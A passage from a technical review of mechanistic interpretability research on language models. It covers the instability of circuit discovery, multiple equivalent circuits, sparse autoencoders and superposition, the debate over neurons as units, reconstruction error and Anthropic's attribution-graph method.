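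Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones, so one circuit could not simply replace another. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. This is plausible, especially because the pattern mostly reversed in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

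The circuits did have a common core. The connections found for all five sets kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Adding the connections found for three or four of the sets closed at least 99% of the performance gap between this strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters.

This stricter core also produced the 85-point difference mentioned in the previous section. In the largest model, its accuracy was about 12% in the connection-level test and about 97% in the component-level test. The core lacked many necessary connections but few necessary components, so keeping whole components restored nearly all the lost accuracy. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The 85-point difference is the extreme case, and the component-level test can inflate accuracy less when a circuit is more complete.

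A failure to find specialisation is informative only if the test can detect specialisation where it exists, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating groups of heads and MLPs confirmed, before any circuit search, that the rules relied on different parts of the model. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. A circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule but 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%.

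So the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. The main study covers one model family, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the input. It didn't test whether the bands differ in which token positions use a connection or which features a component uses internally. Either difference could exist in circuits that look interchangeable at the level of connections.

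### Token positions and single prompts

Automatic searches usually keep or drop each connection at all token positions at once. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors this causes. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, the effects cancel and the search may drop it. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, correcting for cancellation changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%.

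Their alternative scores each connection separately at every position. It also scores connections between positions, which requires splitting a head's computation into queries, keys and values. A head computes its attention scores by matching a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see, then averages vectors called values. On the year task, the position-specific circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of that reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit that includes a connection at one position must include it at every position.

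Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so Haklay and colleagues group tokens by role. For example, they treat "war" and "Black Plague" as the same kind of subject. A language model can assign these roles about as well as a person, judging by the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. But the roles must come in the same order in every prompt, which excludes most ordinary text.

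Other researchers avoid averaging over prompts altogether. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit from a single run, without patching. Their method, ACC++, begins with the score that determines how much a head at position *d* attends to position *s*, before the softmax:

$$\text{score}(d, s) = \sum_{k} (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

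Here *x* is the residual stream at each position, and the directions *u* and *v* and the strengths *σ* come from the head's weights. Since the residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, each term splits into contributions from individual components. The method removes the most influential contributions one at a time until the head's attention to *s* falls below a threshold, then lists the removed contributions as the cause of that attention. Repeating this for earlier heads gives a circuit for one prompt.

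On the indirect object task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two families, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. Pythia-160M's circuits fell into many smaller families that followed the wording instead. One of GPT-2's name movers appears in both families but receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with what looks like a "second item in a pair" signal. When the right name comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These labels are tentative, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of whether their label fits.

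A component-level diagram would miss this difference because it would show the same name mover with the same role in both families. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite case, where different diagrams describe the same computation. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another, so the families may be less distinct than they look. Ordinary circuit searches can't reveal either case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that they return one circuit per task and never check whether the model processes all the examples the same way.

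### Why many circuits work

Suppose twenty connections each add 1 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and a lead of 5 is enough. Any five connections then make a minimal working circuit, so there are 15,504 such circuits, and some pairs of these circuits share no connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this for networks that behave roughly linearly. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that many of them must add up to nearly the same result.

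They also looked for such circuits in GPT-2, using a search that penalised connections it had already selected. Two circuits for the indirect object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. Twenty circuits found this way used 7,382 different connections, only 11 of which were in every circuit.

These circuits are not independent backups. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, although 93% of the larger circuit's connections remained. In the example with twenty connections, by contrast, removing five would have done no harm. Both circuits may depend on the few connections they share, or the rest of the model may interfere once either is damaged. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it may have tended to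 select connections the task depends on.

One of their circuits has three connections and is right 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%, so the model usually prefers the wrong name. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is necessary.

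This tiny circuit probably works for a simpler reason. The head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it can't select a name and should attend about equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit is sufficient for the task, but it gets the right answer by counting names, which is not the method Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

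The number of circuits also depends on what the circuit must reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, several times on the same task. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Some of the variety in published circuits may therefore come from requiring a circuit to reproduce very little of what the model does.

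### Claims about "the" mechanism

A high faithfulness score shows only that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour under the conditions tested. To call it *the* mechanism for that behaviour, a researcher would also need evidence that rival circuits fail or perform the same computation. Most circuit studies provide neither, but Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence that rival circuits for copying perform the same computation.

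The claim that disabling these heads removes X needs tests of the model with those heads disabled, but the circuit doesn't have to be unique. Removing the circuit's connections cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 copying circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. This is strong evidence that the behaviour was removed on the prompts tested. But if a model has different families of circuits for different wordings, the heads found with one wording may not be the ones that matter for another. Self-repair may bring the behaviour back. Disabling a whole head also cuts all of its outgoing connections, including any that serve other behaviours.

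Repeating the search after removing a circuit is a sensible way to check for a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, reports that in four models the repeated search found almost nothing faithful in what was left. This is evidence against a compact backup, but it doesn't rule out one that is spread over many connections or that only other prompts would reveal. A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous behaviour should at least repeat the search, with prompts that differ from those used to find the circuit.

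### Keeping what repeated searches agree on

The simplest remedy for an unstable search is to run it several times. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, although the circuits performed equally well on each other's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most runs select. In their experiments, combining runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Keeping only the connections that every run selects can discard too many, as the poor accuracy of the strict core shows. If two connections can substitute for each other, some runs may select one and some the other, so the circuit loses both.

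Repetition can also provide a formal guarantee. In *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the researchers delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a connection or neuron only if they can be confident that its chance of selection is above a threshold *τ*, such as 95%. Anything the search selects less consistently stays out of the circuit. The circuit is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same if someone adds, deletes or replaces up to *r* examples:

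$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

Anani and colleagues use *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6 for image models, which gives *r* = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. They reach *r* values of up to 59 on larger datasets, but at the same threshold this requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

The certified circuits were much smaller. On the year task in GPT-2 small, the circuit found by ordinary search needed 4% of the model's connections for perfect accuracy, and the certified circuit needed 1%. On the indirect object task, the figures were 30% and 12.9%.

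The gains on images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of the one class of object it was for, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score perfectly on crocodiles. A circuit that is right so much more often than the model is also not a faithful account of it. The guarantee covers only whether the search returns the same circuit after small changes to the data, and a different search could return another circuit that is just as stable.

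### Attention architecture and concentration

Some models may have more concentrated circuits than others. In standard multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several heads share keys and values. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He counted how many heads he had to ablate, starting with the most important, to remove 80% of a model's performance on a task.

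| Task | Pythia (standard) | Qwen2.5 (grouped) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 2–5 heads | 1 head |
| Repeated sequences | 22 and 28 heads, in the two models that could do the task | 2–6 heads |
| Facts known to all models in the family | 50–135 heads | 1 head |

Venkatesh also reports eight heads for factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, so the last entry is uncertain. His explanation is that shared values create a bottleneck, because damage to one set affects every head that uses it. If so, large modern models could be easier to study than older, smaller ones.

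The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Such a head might supply something that almost every task needs. If so, ablating it would break the task without revealing much about how the model does it. Ablating random heads in the middle layers did no such damage, but that doesn't rule this out.

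Rankings by concentration also depend on the chosen cutoff. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one on the indirect object task. At 70% faithfulness, the ordinary model had the smaller circuit. At 95%, the ordinary model needed 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000. Venkatesh's 80% cutoff applies to damage rather than faithfulness, but a different cutoff could change his comparison too.

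## Superposition and the choice of features as units

Neurons are much smaller units than heads and MLPs, but many seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A circuit diagram that contains this neuron is hard to read because the neuron's activity could mean either a cat or a car, and ablating it could affect how the network handles both.

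The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If so, the right units are features, and researchers have to find them. They most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the features it finds depend partly on settings they choose.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example of superposition has three features and a two-dimensional activation space. Each feature gets a unit vector, with 120 degrees between any two of them. To store the feature values *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the network multiplies each vector by its feature's value and adds up the results. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's vector. A unit vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5, so the reading for feature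 1 is:

$$r_1 = a_1 - 0.5\,(a_2 + a_3)$$

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three values. If features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU sets the −1 to zero, but the two active features each read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features have a value of 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. A weak feature can also be lost when a strong one is active. If their values are 0.4 and 1, the weaker feature reads −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero.

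Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The total squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the average is 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*). The network could instead represent two features in perpendicular directions, recover both exactly, and always output *p* for the third, for an average error of *p*(1 − *p*).

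| Chance that a feature is active | Error with three features stored | Error with two stored and one guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.5625 | 0.25 |

Storing all three is better whenever *p* is below one third. At 1%, it reduces the error by a factor of 65.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial features and found the same trade-off. When features were often active, the networks stored the most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions, sometimes in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The networks had fewer dimensions than features, so the results show that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a language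 model has.

Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons. Suppose the two dimensions are neurons, and feature 1 lies along the first neuron. The other two vectors are then (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so the first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds to two.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the overlapping directions from activations alone. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and saves the activation vector *h* from one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the SAE in roughly this form:

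$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

1. The encoder multiplies *h* by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one number for each entry in the dictionary. These entries are called latents.
2. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero and leaves the rest positive.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that latent's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction of *h*.
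4. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few latents active.

In the original design, σ is a ReLU and the loss includes a penalty on the latents' total activation:

$$\text{loss} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The researcher chooses λ, and a higher value leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large. Longer decoder directions with smaller activations could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the length of each direction at 1. A top-k SAE avoids the penalty by keeping the *k* largest activations and setting the others to zero. But this gives every token the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated the text is, and the researcher still has to choose *k*.

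Researchers also choose the number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons (*Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023).

After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a label such as "Texas". Strictly, a labelled latent is a feature of the dictionary, though people often call it a feature of the model. The loss rewards a compact description of the activations, whether or not it consists of directions that later layers use. To show that the network uses a latent as a variable, researchers still have to intervene on it, as they would with a head or a neuron. They also have to account for the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out.

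### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad latent often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits, and one for encoded ASCII characters. The network was the same in both cases, so the number of base64 features depends on the size of the dictionary.

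Larger dictionaries can also combine features that the network represents separately. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only the "blue square" latent.

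The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features have the value 1. Two latents, one for each feature, have a total activation of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower, although the network has no special representation for blue squares.

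The same incentive causes absorption, where a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Suppose one latent fires on words that start with S, and another on the word "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can include that information in the "short" latent's direction and leave the general latent off. The general latent then fires on "small" and "sharp" but not on "short".

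Absorption is hard to notice because researchers usually label a latent from the texts that activate it. In this example all of those texts would contain words that start with S, so the label would look right, and the missing word would never appear among them. Someone who used a general latent to detect deception could likewise miss one kind of lie if a narrower latent had absorbed it.

### Looking for canonical units

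If larger dictionaries only divided the same features more finely, researchers could choose a dictionary size based on how much detail they wanted. Leask and colleagues tested the stronger hypothesis that a dictionary of some size gives "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further.

In their first experiment, SAE stitching, Leask and colleagues move latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary probably contained that information already, and the stitched version includes it twice. They used eight SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

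Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, adding a latent to the smaller dictionary tended to improve it if the latent's similarity to everything already there was below 0.7. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of these fires on "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 2.70 on text that doesn't activate this latent and 3.29 on text that does. The larger SAE's error rose only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller dictionary was missing some information altogether.

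The other latents in the larger dictionary mostly repeated information from the smaller one. Some were narrower versions of a single latent, as in ordinary splitting, but others resembled several latents, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and described each of the 49,152 directions with an average of about four of them. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

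These experiments are better evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete than that large ones consist of compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the "Einstein" latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. A meta-SAE is also trained to give sparse descriptions, like the SAE it analyses, so the parts it finds may not be the ones the network uses. But the meta-SAE's latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests they aren't just an artefact of applying the method twice.

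Even at a fixed dictionary size, it is doubtful that SAEs find a unique set of features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that independently trained SAEs can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. A group of directions may therefore be a more reliable unit than a single direction.

Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. This is sensible for steering a model, because researchers can check whether the steering works. It helps less with showing that a model lacks a feature, since the feature may just be missing from the chosen dictionary, as "make sure" was.

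### Dictionaries for random networks

An SAE's latents can have sensible labels without describing anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, lists SAEs among the methods that produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues for this.

Random layers can preserve much of the information in their input. The word "Texas" enters the network as the same vector each time, apart from the information about its position, and random layers often turn it into similar activations. An SAE can then learn a latent that activates on them. The label "Texas" correctly describes the text that activates this latent, but the network does nothing useful with the information.

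Interpretability scores usually measure how well a description predicts when a latent fires. Latents from an SAE trained on a random network can also score well, so a high score is weak evidence that a latent plays a part in a learned computation. As with alignment maps, a copy of the network with random weights is a useful comparison. If an SAE for the real network scored 0.80 and one for the random copy scored 0.75, most of the 0.80 would reflect structure in the text rather than what the model had learned.

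SAEs can still be useful despite the random-network result. Ablating a latent from a trained network may have a large and specific effect on the output, whereas a random network has no useful behaviour to affect. But that evidence comes from the intervention, which researchers can also perform on neurons.

### Transluce's neuron circuits

Neurons have some advantages over latents. The architecture determines how many there are, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size, and using neurons adds no reconstruction error. The main objection to using neurons has been that people can't interpret them.

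The research lab Transluce began to challenge this in 2024, when Choi, Huang and colleagues published *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* and released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and Choi and colleagues kept the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activations. The chosen descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. However, these metrics have the weakness just described, since they test when a neuron fires and not what it does.

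*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also from Transluce, provides causal evidence. It argues that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs wrongly used the coordinates of an MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before this matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller. At that point, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training.

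A better method for ranking neurons, RelP, closed the remaining gap. The usual method estimates a neuron's effect by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. RelP treats each nonlinear operation as a fixed linear one for a given input, so it needs only one gradient calculation. On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all the behaviour. The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

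They also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku by using learned features. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

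So neurons, like learned features, can represent the intermediate step. But the readable circuit contains only 23 of the 257 neurons. The researchers chose them partly because their descriptions made sense, and had also excluded 12 neurons by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Grouping neurons would make the circuit easier to interpret, but researchers would again have to choose a unit.

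### "Already clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argues that he and others misread the original evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition in InceptionV1, which he had helped to find. He says the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have, and that other neurons in late layers were confusing because of flaws in the architecture and weak tools. In a network with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, he found at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

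Cammarata also trained versions of this model across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition would lead us to expect. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This looks much like splitting in SAEs, except that the size of the network sets the level of detail, so the developer chooses it rather than the researcher.

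For language models, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. His preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B are that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

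Cammarata says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects as it trains. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

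An imaginative person can find a connection between almost any two things, so following a neuron through training is much better evidence than finding a theme afterwards. But knowing how a neuron acquired two meanings doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone who sees this neuron fire still doesn't know whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself".

### Tests and criticism

The essay met strong criticism as well as praise. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. There is no agreed way to measure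 such a percentage, but Hilton's general point is fair, because a list of what each neuron does is still far from explaining how the model works.

A companion study that appeared in November weakens Potts's objection. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many small ones and uses only a few for each token. They found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these small MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, then grouped its firings by the role they play. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

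Their written descriptions let a judge model distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text. This comparison is easy because random text is seldom about anything close to the neuron's subject. A harder test was to ablate a neuron and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. The second test gives better evidence because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model depends on from the neuron.

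The sparsity result may be partly specific to this model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which doesn't use mixtures of experts, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a person explaining one of its predictions has more neurons to read.

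Another reply to the objection that neurons are polysemantic is to look at what a neuron writes instead of what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

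Readable neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The dimensions of GPT-2 small make this plausible. Its 12 layers contain 36,864 MLP neurons, each writing along its own fixed direction, but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so those directions have to overlap even if every neuron has one clear function. If Linsefors is right, neurons may be good units for describing what MLPs compute, but researchers still need learned directions to describe what the residual stream carries between layers.

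A neuron's main role may not be the one that matters for safety. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description that omitted tornadoes would predict this neuron's behaviour almost perfectly on ordinary text but fail whenever the rare role mattered.

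## What feature-based explanations leave unexplained

Even with perfect labels, an explanation in terms of features would leave out part of the network's activity, because an SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* of an activation *h* is rarely exact:

$$h = \hat{h} + e$$

Nothing in the reconstruction error *e* has a label, so the explanation omits it, however much it affects the output.

### How much a small error can hide

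Researchers usually report the size of the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where *h̄* is the average activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained counts every direction equally, but later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −10 or 10, depending on the topic of a request, and the second is −1 or 1, depending on whether to refuse it. A dictionary that reproduces the first coordinate exactly and always sets the second to 0 leaves 1/101 of the variance unexplained, or about 1%. If later layers use only the second coordinate to decide whether to refuse, that 1% contains the entire cause of the refusal.

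A more relevant test is to put *ĥ* in place of *h*, run the rest of the model, and see how much worse it predicts text. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss *L*, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Many studies then convert it to a fraction of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

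This fraction tends to look good because the baseline is so bad. A model with its whole residual stream set to zero can't use the prompt at all, so almost any reconstruction does much better.

Figures in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) show how misleading the percentage of loss recovered can be. A small language model was trained to a loss of 2.71, and a simplified version had a loss of 2.94. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,277, or 10.83. Against that baseline, the simplified version recovers 97% of the loss. But the original model had already reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training. Most of the fall in loss comes early, so a small remaining gap can represent most of what the model learned.

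Bushnaq and colleagues call this second figure the pretraining compute recovered. The only other published case they know of is an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Inserting it at a single layer made the model perform about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Explaining many layers requires a substitution at each one, and the errors can compound.

### What the error contains

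Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map that predicts the error *e* from *h*, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations. Such a map should pick up features that the dictionary lacks. If the network stores a feature along some direction and the SAE has no latent for it, the error contains the feature's value times that direction, and a linear map can read the value from *h*.

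The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Linear probes predicted the size of the error more accurately, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues then separated the error into the part that the linear map predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear error. However, this extrapolates from a limited set of SAEs, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did shrink a little.

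The linear and nonlinear errors seem to differ in kind. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, while one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% and had latents that were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Each error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise. A better method for choosing which latents to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

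Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee that SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, SAE errors changed the predicted probabilities about two to four and a half times as much. Later work found that the difference disappears when the random direction is replaced with the direction from one real activation to another. Networks are probably insensitive to most random directions because ordinary text rarely produces variation along them. On this reading, SAE errors do more damage than random ones because they lie in directions the network uses, not because they are unusually harmful.

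Even a small reconstruction error wouldn't prove that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had explained the rest correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features.

### How attribution graphs work

To explain how features at one layer produce features at the next, researchers have to get through the nonlinear MLPs between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic developed for this:

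1. **Train transcoders.** A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output with a few active features. Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one.
2. **Build a replacement model.** The transcoders' predictions take the place of all the MLPs, while attention works as before.
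3. **Correct it for one prompt.** At each layer and token, the researchers add the difference between the MLP's real output and the predicted one. These corrections are the error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators that rescale the residual stream at their values on this prompt.
4. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the input tokens, active features, error nodes and output logits. With everything else frozen, features affect each other linearly, so the weight of a connection is the source's activation times a fixed number. The weights going into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold.
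5. **Prune, group and test.** The researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output and group similar features by hand. They then suppress or swap these groups in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In transcoder *l*, with *a* for the feature activations, *W* for the output weights and *ŷ* for the predicted MLP output, the first step amounts to:

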